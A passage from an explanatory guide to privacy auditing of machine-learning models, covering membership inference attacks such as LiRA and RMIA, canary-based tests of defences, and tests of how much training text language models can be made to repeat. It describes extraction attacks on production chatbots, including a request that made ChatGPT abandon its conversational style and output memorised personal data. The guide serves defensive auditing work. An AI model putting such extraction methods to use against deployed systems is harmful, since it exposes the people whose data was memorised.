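3. Fit two Gaussians to the scaled values, one for the models that saw the file, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and one for the models that did not, with μ_out and σ²_out.
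4. Ask the target model about Mr X, scale its answer in the same way to get a value s, and divide the height of the first Gaussian at s by the height of the second:

 Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

5. Flag Mr X as a member if Λ is above a threshold, which the tester sets so that no more than, say, 0.1% of non-members exceed it.

Suppose the target model gives two patients their correct diagnosis with the same probability, 0.99, which scales to about 4.6. For both patients, the shadow models' scaled outputs have a standard deviation of 1, whether or not the patient's file was in the training data. The first patient is a typical case, and the shadow models average 4.8 with her file and 4.5 without it. Λ is then about 1, so the target's output is no evidence either way. The second patient has an unusual form of the disease, and the shadow models average 5 with his file and 1 without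 it. The target's output is therefore about 590 times as likely if the model trained on his file (Λ ≈ 590). An attack that applies a single threshold to the model's confidence would give the same result for both patients.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test can achieve a higher TPR at the same FPR. The lemma assumes that the tester knows both distributions exactly. LiRA only estimates them, and it considers only the model's output on one record, so a stronger attack may exist.

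In tests with 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set and 27.6% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For a small language model, it identified 1.4%. Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack on CIFAR-10 while adding its components one at a time. A single threshold on the loss found no members, and a separate threshold for each record found 1.7%. Scaling the confidence raised this to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model on 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each picture raised it to 8.4%, because the model had also trained on such versions.

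The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the developer trained the model. LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models' data shared no records with the target's, though it did worse when that data came from a different source. When the shadow models used a different neural network architecture from the target's, the TPR against one publicly available model fell only from 5% to 4%. The tests also confirmed that the gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to safety, since some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA could find.

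LiRA's main drawback is the computation needed to train shadow models. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64 shadow models, but performance fell quickly with fewer, because a handful of values is not enough to estimate a variance for each record. Estimating one variance for all records helps. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, at about seven minutes each. For a model that takes a week to train, even 64 copies may be impractical.

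Testing a new record can also require training new shadow models that include it. An "offline" version of LiRA avoids this by using only models trained without the record and measuring how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full version with the same number of models.

### A cheaper attack

In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) introduced an attack called RMIA that can work with a single shadow model, which they call a reference model. To test a record, RMIA compares it with many others that the target model has not seen, rather than fitting Gaussians for each record.

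The tester first calculates how much more confidence the target model has in a record x than the reference models have on average:

r(x) = p_target(x) / p_reference(x)

The tester then calculates the same ratio for many random records z from the population. The score of x is the share of these records for which r(x)/r(z) is at least γ, where γ is 1 or slightly larger. The tester flags x as a member if its score reaches a threshold β. When γ is 1, the expected FPR is 1 − β, so with a threshold of 0.999 the tester wrongly flags about 0.1% of non-members.

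For example, the target model might give a patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.95, while the reference models average 0.60, a ratio of about 1.58. If only one in 2,000 random outsiders has a ratio that high, the patient's score is 0.9995 and RMIA flags the record. The outsiders' ratios show how much the target model normally differs from the reference models. LiRA has to estimate this variation separately for each record, which is why it needs so many models.

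With one or two reference models, RMIA's true-positive rate at low false-positive rates was two to four times that of earlier attacks. On CIFAR-100, with one reference model and a threshold that allowed no false alarms, RMIA found about ten times as many members as LiRA. The offline version of RMIA uses reference models that were not trained on the records under test, so a tester can reuse the same models for any later record.

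Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is the stronger attack when computation is not a constraint. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA beats LiRA at every compute budget. Jebreel and Sánchez say that newer attacks do not outperform LiRA once the tester has more than 128 shadow models, and they cite a study in which LiRA found substantially more members than RMIA at an FPR of 0.1%. A tester with enough shadow models for LiRA can also run RMIA on them with little extra computation and report the higher result.

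### How many of the flagged people are members

The 98% in the opening example depends on the test having equal numbers of members and non-members, but an attacker may face a different mix. Suppose the 10,000 patients in the register live in a region of a million people, and the attacker has everyone's records. Members then make up 1% of the candidates. At the same TPR and FPR, the attack flags 500 members and 990 non-members, so only about 34% of the people it flags are in the register.

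The share of flagged records that really are members is the attack's precision. It depends on the base rate π, the share of members among the candidates:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Jebreel and colleagues, including Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, measured the effect by attacking CIFAR-10 models with LiRA. They compared a standard model with one trained to avoid overfitting, for instance by varying the training images more. A third model also used measures against overfitting, but started from parameters learned from a much larger public image collection (transfer learning). The table gives their average results for a target FPR of 0.1%, with the invented example for comparison.

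| Model | TPR | FPR | Precision at π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| Standard training | 10.2% | 0.10% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| Less overfitting | 2.8% | 0.19% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| Less overfitting and transfer learning | 0.56% | 0.11% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

The better-trained models leaked less and were slightly more accurate. With both improvements, if 1% of the people tested were in the training data, 95% of those flagged would be false alarms. This supports Domingo-Ferrer's argument that many victims could plausibly deny being in the data.

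The attacker in these tests also had to choose a threshold without knowing which records were members. Most evaluations of LiRA set the threshold using the target model's true membership labels, which an outsider would not have. Jebreel and Sánchez set the threshold using shadow models, and it transferred poorly to models that did not overfit. When they aimed for an FPR of 0.001% against the second model in the table, the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. At a base rate of 1%, precision was 67%, compared with 100% when they set the threshold using the true labels.

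An attack with low precision can still do harm. In the psychiatric example, being flagged raises the probability that a person is in the register from 1% to 34%. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that an attacker could use such results to choose people for further investigation. The right base rate depends on the threat model. Someone who already suspects that a colleague is in the register, for example, starts with a probability far above 1%.

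Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR and FPR to precision because neither depends on the base rate, which testers often don't know. A sensible report would give both rates and work out the precision for each attacker in the threat model. It should also state how many false alarms the FPR is based on. With only 10, as in the invented example, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, which would put the precision at a base rate of 1% between 51% and 22%.

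Jebreel and Sánchez also tested whether LiRA would flag the same records again if the developer retrained the model. They repeated the test 12 times, changing only the random choices in training. At a target FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. A hospital therefore can't run the attack once, delete the records it flags and assume that the rest are safe. The results were more consistent when records were ranked by how much their likelihood ratios changed depending on whether they were in the training data, so a hospital could use this ranking to protect a larger group of exposed patients. The instability doesn't mean that patients are safe, because each version of the model may leak different records.

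Developers who lack the resources to run these tests can use the study's simpler warning sign, which is the model's average loss on new data divided by its average loss on the training data. This ratio takes little compute. It was 71 for the standard model and below 2 for the two others. Across 41 configurations, models with higher ratios were more vulnerable to LiRA. Like the accuracy gap, the ratio can't identify the exposed records.

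### The most exposed records

The TPR at a low FPR has a similar weakness, because it is still a share of all the members. The safety of other patients' records does not help a patient whose record leaks. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an absurd "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. Over the whole dataset, the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most one divided by the number of records, so adding records makes the defence look better while that person remains fully exposed.

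Real models have a milder version of this problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the images, to calculate a separate TPR for every image. An image's TPR is the share of models trained on it for which LiRA flags it, with a threshold that allows false alarms in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. The TPR was about 4% over the whole dataset but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The most vulnerable images included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

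Few people can train 20,000 models for a test, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries in the training data of 64 models, with each canary in a random half of the models. One guess per canary per model gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms. Testing the 500 most vulnerable real images would have worked less well. Their combined TPR was only 63%, because vulnerability falls off quickly after the first few.

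For an ordinary classifier, good canaries are images with random wrong labels. A model that has learned what trucks look like will label a picture of a truck "frog" only if it has memorised that picture. Because the labels are random, memorising one canary does not help the model predict the labels of the others, so each remains as isolated as a real outlier.

Aerni and colleagues used this method to re-test five defences that come without a mathematical guarantee:

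- HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from the predictions that each record receives from models that had not seen it.
- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on synthetic images, which it generates with the help of a model trained on the real ones.
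- Self-supervised learning learns the features of the images without using their labels, then adds a simple classifier. The test covered two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They adapted the attack and the canaries to each defence where necessary. Since HAMP hides the true confidence scores, they counted how many of 18 altered versions of an image the model labelled correctly. Self-supervised learning mostly ignores labels, so they used unusual images from another dataset as canaries and attacked the part of the model that extracts features, which requires white-box access. SELENA was vulnerable to near-duplicates, because a model trained on a mislabelled image will also mislabel a near-copy of it and can pass that error on to the final model.

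The table compares the paper's own run of the standard LiRA test over ordinary images with the adapted test on canaries. It gives both true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Accuracy on new images | TPR, ordinary images | TPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
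| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation seemed the safest of the five defences in the standard test but was the second worst when tested on canaries. Some earlier researchers had supported the method's privacy claims by checking that its synthetic images did not look like the real ones.

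The last three defences in the table use DP-SGD with so little noise that the mathematical guarantee gives no meaningful protection. ε was above 100 million for the high-accuracy version. Papers proposing new defences usually compare them with DP-SGD at a much smaller ε, which makes DP-SGD much less accurate and the new defence appear more useful. Aerni and colleagues instead used recent improvements to DP-SGD and tuned it to be about as accurate as the new defences. The medium version was slightly more accurate than HAMP, the best of the five defences on canaries, and leaked about a tenth as much.

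The advantage disappears at the highest accuracies. Raising the accuracy of DP-SGD from 91.1% to 91.8% increased the attack's TPR on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA's reported accuracy and TPR are both better, but the TPR is artificially low because the near-duplicate that gives a canary away was in the training data only half the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included the near-duplicate, the attack was almost perfect. None of the methods combined top accuracy with good protection for the most exposed records, which is what Feldman's theory would predict.

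These results also call for caution about the low TPRs that Jebreel and Sánchez found in well-trained models. RelaxLoss, too, limits overfitting, and it reduced the TPR on ordinary images to 2.2% while leaving most canaries exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez did not plant canaries, so their results show that the typical record was fairly safe but do not establish whether the most vulnerable records were.

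Aerni and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, and they don't claim that their attacks or canaries are the strongest possible. A canary represents the worst case only if the real data contains similar records. CIFAR-10 contains mislabelled images, and a hospital's data will probably contain a few wrong diagnoses and some very unusual patients. The hospital could add invented files with random diagnoses as canaries to the training data for test versions of its classifier, attack those versions, and leave the canaries out of the model it releases. The result would apply to the hospital's training procedure, and the hospital could use the same two rates to check a claimed ε.

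### One model and one record

Before releasing a model, the hospital wants to know how exposed a patient is in that particular model. The figure of 99.9% for the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 image is an average over thousands of different training sets, so it does not quite measure this kind of exposure. Whether a record is an outlier depends on the other records in the training set. A 95-year-old patient may stand out in one training set but not in another that includes several people of that age.

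*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) defined separate tests for an average model and record, for a fixed model and for a fixed record. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) fixed both the record and the rest of the training data. The usual "average" test draws a new training set for every model. The paper's "specific" test instead trains half of its models on the actual training set, each from different random starting parameters. It trains the other half on the same set with the record in question replaced by another. The record's risk is how well the attack tells the two groups apart.

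Guépin and colleagues then counted how many high-risk records the average test classed as low-risk. A record was high-risk if the attack's AUC for it in the specific test was above 0.8. The average test missed 40% of these records for an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and all of them for a small network that predicts people's salary bracket from census data. For synthetic data generators, it missed up to 94%.

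Guépin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the TPR, calling a record high-risk if its TPR was above 60%. The average test then missed 67% of the high-risk records for the image classifier and 58% for the salary model. But the FPR was 10% for the image classifier and 30% for the salary model, where the attack found too little at lower rates. The study therefore does not show how many records an average test would miss at an FPR of 0.1%. The training sets were also small, with 1,000 to 10,000 records. They suspect that whether a record is an outlier varies less in larger datasets, which would make the average test more reliable there.

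Guépin and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that a record's average risk is the mean of its risks in the individual training sets. The average test can thus overstate the danger to some patients and understate it for others. It also underestimates attackers who know a lot about the training data. When the researchers gave the attacker the entire training set, withholding only whether the target record was in it, the mean AUC in the specific test rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The average test showed no such increase.

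The specific test takes a lot of computation because half of its models must be retrained for each record. Guépin and colleagues used 256 models for the image classifier and 500 for the salary predictor. A hospital could reserve it for a few patients whose records look unusual or who rank high in a LiRA test. Aerni and colleagues' canary test is a partial substitute, since it varies only the 500 canaries and keeps the other 49,500 images the same in every model.

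### Choosing an attack

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares LiRA and RMIA with older and newer attacks under two threat models. In audit mode, the tester knows which records are members and uses this to choose each attack's best settings, mainly its thresholds. In attack mode, an outsider must choose the settings using shadow models. The tester and the outsider both see only the model's outputs and have other data from the same source. The difference between an attack's results in the two modes shows how much it depends on information that only the developer has.

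Besides balanced accuracy and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, the benchmark includes a measure for people who need to find nearly every member. For example, a copyright owner who suspects that a model was trained on their work may prefer checking many false alarms by hand to missing a member. Chen and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that the attack misses only 0.1% of members and measure how many non-members it still rules out.

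Two of the other attacks did well. The class-threshold attack, which the benchmark calls Metric MIA, flags a record if the model's confidence exceeds a limit set separately for each class. Quantile MIA trains another model to predict how confident the target would be about a record if that record were a non-member. The table shows some of the results, with those for audit mode in the three columns on the right. ImageNet100 is a collection of larger photographs in 100 classes.

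| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 (audit / attack mode) | Balanced accuracy, ImageNet100 (audit / attack mode) | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.2% / 67.5% | 60.3% / 59.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| RMIA | 75.3% / 74.3% | 60.6% / 60.3% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Class thresholds (confidence) | 81.9% / 80.3% | 62.9% / 56.0% | 8.7% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
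| Quantile MIA | 80.5% / 80.5% | 57.3% / 51.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The ranking of attacks depends on both the measure and the data. On CIFAR-100, Quantile MIA is among the best attacks by balanced accuracy but the worst of the four at a low FPR. At that FPR, RMIA has the highest TPR on CIFAR-100 but identifies no members on CIFAR-10, where LiRA does best. On ImageNet100, the class-threshold attack does best in audit mode, but LiRA and RMIA outperform it in attack mode.

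In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, LiRA had a TPR of 27.6%, compared with 1.4% for an attack with class thresholds. Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse in their benchmark, but they trained only five shadow models, while Carlini and colleagues used 256, and LiRA is known to deteriorate with fewer than 64. Their CIFAR-100 model also overfitted severely, labelling 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 62% of new ones. Such overfitting makes simple attacks on the model's confidence more effective than they would be against a well-trained model. The benchmark is therefore a better guide for testers with little compute than for those with enough to run a full LiRA test.

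Chen and colleagues advise practitioners to reduce overfitting and to compare several attacks on their own kind of model before relying on one. They recommend class thresholds for audits, Quantile MIA for simulating an outsider, RMIA where false alarms are a serious problem, and BlindMI One-class for checking whether a developer's attempt to remove records from a model worked.

The general advice to compare attacks has the most support. The recommendation to use Quantile MIA fits the results on CIFAR-100, where the attack did equally well in both modes. It also had the highest balanced accuracy, 73%, when Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to fine-tune a model trained on a large public collection. But on ImageNet100 its balanced accuracy fell to 51% in attack mode, little better than guessing. RMIA also leads at a low FPR only in some settings. In a model trained with DP-SGD, it found 0.14%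 of members, while class thresholds found about 3%.

A hospital that can train only five shadow models should therefore run at least RMIA and the class-threshold attack, and judge the model by whichever attack finds more members at an FPR of 0.1%. If it can train 64 or more, it should add LiRA and plant canaries. Either way, it should record the number of shadow models next to the result.

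## Testing how much text a language model can be made to repeat

A language model can also output pieces of its training data, so developers run separate tests for extraction. In the usual test, which researchers call discoverable extraction, the developer gives the model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The developer repeats this with many passages and reports the share that match.

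In the most common version, the model is given the first 50 tokens of a passage (the prefix) and has to reproduce the next 50 (the suffix). The tester usually takes the token to which the model assigns the highest probability at each step. This method, called greedy decoding, always produces the same continuation for a given prefix, so the tester makes only one attempt per passage.

An outsider doesn't have the training data, so they wouldn't know which openings to try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured how much difference this makes for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They prompted the model with short random snippets of text until it had generated several hundred billion tokens, then searched the output for training data. This recovered 35% of the passages the usual test had identified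 as memorised, plus 618 it had missed. The usual test therefore finds more than this kind of attacker would.

### What counts as a match

The match rate depends heavily on the settings. Researchers have used prefixes of between 32 and 500 tokens, and a longer prefix tends to raise the rate because it gives the model more context. Requiring a longer match lowers the rate but makes each match stronger evidence that the model has seen the passage, since a good model can often guess the next few words of a passage it hasn't seen.

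In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model can complete text it was not trained on. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. When 10 tokens had to match, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. When 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the researchers traced the 0.04% to text that was probably in the training data after all.

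Nasr and colleagues chose 50 tokens for a similar reason. They compared a large training dataset with news articles written later and found no shared text longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to be safe.

Exact matching misses near-copies, so many developers also count approximate matches, in which up to 10% of the tokens differ (5 out of 50). In Google's *Gemma* (2024), the report on its first family of open models, approximate matching found roughly 50% more memorised text than exact matching. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it found about 24 times as much as exact matching.

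Google regards an approximate match as less severe than an exact one, but for privacy, the severity depends on which tokens differ. If a model repeats a patient's letter with five wrong tokens, the errors might be in the patient's phone number and keep it private, or they might all be in the greeting, in which case everything sensitive has leaked.

### Why one attempt is not enough

Most chatbots pick each token at random according to its probability instead of using greedy decoding, so the same prompt can produce different answers and an attacker can keep trying. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this matters. Pythia 12B gave the correct token the highest probability for the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but ranked the 37th correct token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token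 there and never returned to the correct text, so the usual test would have recorded the passage as safe. With random sampling, the model reproduced the whole suffix in 16.2% of attempts, which means an attacker would succeed after about six tries on average.

If one attempt reproduces a passage with probability q, the probability that n independent attempts reproduce it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

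If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and about 3,000 have a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to make all these attempts. The tester feeds the model the complete passage and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens in the suffix to get q. This takes no more computation than the usual test. Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results agreed with the formula.

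A further test used 10,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose staff emails are public and were in the models' training data. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the emails' suffixes with greedy decoding, but 9.04% were extractable with unlimited attempts. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower extraction rate for any given number of attempts.

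Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, but q, the chance of sampling the whole passage in one attempt, is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A user of an ordinary chatbot would need about 135 attempts for an even chance of extracting it. In the Enron tests on Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction didn't reach the greedy rate until users had more than 17 attempts.

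Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n, the number of queries, or p, the probability that at least one of them extracts the text, because the tolerable risk depends on the text. A developer might accept that users will often extract stock phrases, but even a 10% chance of extracting personal data at least once may be too high. The developer can base n on the threat model. For example, an outsider limited to 1,000 queries a day can make 100,000 in just over three months.

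With that many attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in Pythia 2.8B's training data. At p = 0.9, 500,000 attempts were enough to produce 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. This is good evidence that most of the extracted text was memorised. However, the 10,000 emails came from a spam-research collection and may be harder to predict than office emails.

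Cooper and colleagues make the comparison more rigorous by requiring a threshold set from unseen passages of the same kind. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, the tester sets the threshold at the fifth-highest q among them. A training passage counts as memorised only if its q is higher. For OLMo 2 and the Wikipedia passages, about 2.6% of the 50-token suffixes were memorised, after subtracting the expected false positives, and only 1.1% of the 10-token ones. The shorter suffixes had produced far more matches in the raw test, but the model could also guess many unseen ones, which raised their threshold.

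This approach can also show that a model has memorised text that nobody could realistically extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, using a newer book by the same author for comparison. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that 100,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of reproducing word for word. Extracting some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes both tests, with the developer stating the number of attempts.

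A developer shouldn't dismiss personal data that fails the second test. A phone number or date of birth has a limited number of possible values, so an attacker who can see the model's probabilities can score every candidate instead of waiting for the model to produce the right one.

### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a test for this kind of attack that adds canaries, pieces of text containing a random secret, to the training data. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on financial news and added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". A billion nine-digit numbers could have ended the sentence. If the model assigns a higher probability to the planted number than to nearly all the others, it must have learned that number from the training data.

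After training, Carlini and colleagues ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave them. They defined the canary's exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9, the maximum. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9. A number the model hadn't learned at all would typically rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the candidates in rank order.

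Developers can use exposure to choose between ways of training a model. Carlini and colleagues trained two versions of a language model to almost the same accuracy and found that they differed greatly in how strongly they memorised a canary. In one version, planting the canary nine times was enough to make it extractable. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early, did not prevent this memorisation. Google used the method to limit leakage from Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users.

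Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computation, so testers often estimate exposure from a sample. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, compared each canary with 256 others they had not planted. Ranking first among so few candidates shows only that the exposure is at least about 8. That may be enough to detect leakage, but it doesn't distinguish a canary that an attacker could guess at once from one that would take a million guesses. Marek and colleagues also checked whether the model would output the secret after a prefix of 10 tokens.

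Testers need both measurements because exposure measures rank, not the probability of extraction. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so its maximum exposure is about 13.3. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a code can have this exposure and still not appear in the model's output, for instance because the model continues with something other than a code.

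Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI also found that canary results depend on how the tester plants the canaries. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. Each canary was an email paired with a rewritten version that ended in a four-digit code. Some of the original emails also contained the code, while in others it was blacked out.

When the code was visible in the original email, the models showed very little sign of having memorised it, even after many repetitions. They could copy the code from the email, so memorising it would hardly have improved their predictions. When the code was hidden, the models had to predict it from the rest of the email, and they could memorise it after only a few repetitions. A developer who plants only visible codes could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

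A hospital might fine-tune a model to write consultation reports from doctors' notes. If a patient's name is in both the notes and the report, the model can copy it. If a doctor added a diagnosis only to the report, the model had to predict it and is more likely to memorise it. The hospital should therefore plant some canaries in both the notes and the reports, and others only in the reports.

Other canaries in the training data can also change a canary's exposure. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a mixture of canaries, some appearing only twice and others up to 64 times. The canaries that appeared twice had clearly raised exposure in this mixture, but when every canary appeared just twice, their exposure was no higher than if the model had never seen them. As in the Hubble experiments, timing also mattered, and a few appearances near the end of training could have more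 effect than a larger number of earlier ones.

These experiments do not show which arrangement best represents real data. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing the model with the secret visible in the prompt, hidden, or replaced by a different one, and repeating the tests with other timings and sets of canaries. A model that outputs the replacement is copying from the prompt, while one that outputs the original has memorised it. Testers who use canaries to estimate epsilon must make similar choices.

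### What developers publish

Google has reported passage-test results for several of its models. Its testers use prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens and count exact and approximate matches separately. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorisation rates below 0.1%. Google describes the rates for Gemma 3 as much lower than those for all earlier models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which covers a family of larger commercial models, reports a similar improvement from a test of more than 700,000 documents. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a test of about a million passages detected no memorisation in a model trained with differential privacy.

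The testers also run an automated scanner on the text they have classified as memorised, to search for many types of personal information and grade each by severity. The scanner ignores context, so it produces many false alarms, and Google says the results probably overestimate the amount of personal data. The scanner flagged some of the text memorised by the first Gemma models. For Gemma 2, Google reported that 0.00026% of the memorised data contained personal information of lower severity and that none contained any of high severity. For Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2.5 models, the scanner flagged nothing.

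The Gemma 2 percentage is hard to interpret. If it is a share of the memorised passages, there must have been at least 385,000 of them. With a memorisation rate below 0.1%, that would require testing more than 385 million passages. The percentage may instead be a share of all the text tested.

Finding no personal data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the scanner checks only the memorised passages. If a developer tests 700,000 passages and the model has memorised 0.01% of them, the scanner checks only 70. If it finds nothing, up to about 4% of the model's memorised text could still contain personal data, at the 95% confidence level.

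The test can also miss personal data that the model has memorised without the text that follows it. If a model completes a sentence with someone's real phone number and then continues differently from the original, the 50 tokens don't match, so the test doesn't pass the number to the scanner. Hayes and colleagues avoided this in a small experiment by using phone numbers themselves as the suffixes and the text before them as the prefixes. Greedy decoding underestimated the risk most for numbers with many copies in the training data. The researchers recommend measuring extraction rates for personal data separately. A developer can do this for names, addresses and diagnoses too, as long as the test includes similar details that were not in the training data. Otherwise, a common name that the model guessed would count as a leak.

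Even a model with a low average rate can have memorised a few documents almost completely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models available in the summer of 2025. They recovered about three-quarters of one famous novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to a family for which Google had reported very low memorisation. They recovered nearly all of the novel from another model but only 4% from a third. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results. Most of their attempts, which covered 11 copyrighted books, recovered 10% of the text or less.

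Ahmed and colleagues were interested in copyright. Famous novels are unusual because the internet contains so many copies and quotations of them. Private records are rarely repeated so often, but a hospital should still check any letters copied into several files.

### Testing only the finished product

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then teaching it to answer questions helpfully and to refuse certain requests. This second stage can hide memorised text from testers without removing it from the model.

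In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested the model behind ChatGPT, first using the kind of attack that had worked on open models. The model generated 50 million tokens, of which only 0.02% were part of a 50-token passage copied from the web, a lower share than for any other model in the study. For a closely related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation, the share was about 0.85%.

They then found a type of request that made the chatbot abandon its usual conversational style. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages of its training data. OpenAI had not published that data, so they identified the passages by searching nine terabytes of text from the web. They also checked 15,000 outputs from the attack for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9% contained genuine details that the model had memorised. That percentage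 does not describe ordinary conversations.

Nasr and colleagues then ran the usual passage test on text they knew the chatbot had memorised. They took the 1,000 longest extracted passages, gave the chatbot all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked it to continue. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, while the related model, which was closer to a base model, completed 75%. The passage test had therefore failed on the chatbot for reasons that had little to do with how much it had memorised.

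OpenAI learned of the attack before publication and worked with Nasr and colleagues to reduce the risk. The attack was specific to ChatGPT, and the researchers could not make it work on the other commercial models they tried. Google now includes a version of it in its own tests. In those tests, over half of 3,750 attempts made the Gemini 2.5 models abandon their normal behaviour, but only about 0.2% of the resulting text was memorised, and much of that was standard code or web text. The low rate is reassuring about this known attack, but the ChatGPT case suggests that the next attack may be different.

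Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers should run the passage test on the base model as well as the chatbot. The same reasoning suggests testing both with and without filters that block copied text or remove names. Outside auditors often can't test the base model because companies rarely give them access to it.

Testing only the base model also misses sensitive data added during fine-tuning. The hospital's medical reports are in the fine-tuning data, so the hospital should test the fine-tuned model directly, with its internal tool's filters switched off. For comparison, it can use reports written after the training data was collected, which the model hasn't seen. It should then repeat the test through the tool its doctors will use and record the two results separately.

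## Membership tests on language models and the choice of comparison data

A membership test on a language model requires a set of members and a comparable set of non-members. If the sets differ in anything besides membership, such as when people wrote the texts, an attack can succeed even though the model has memorised nothing.

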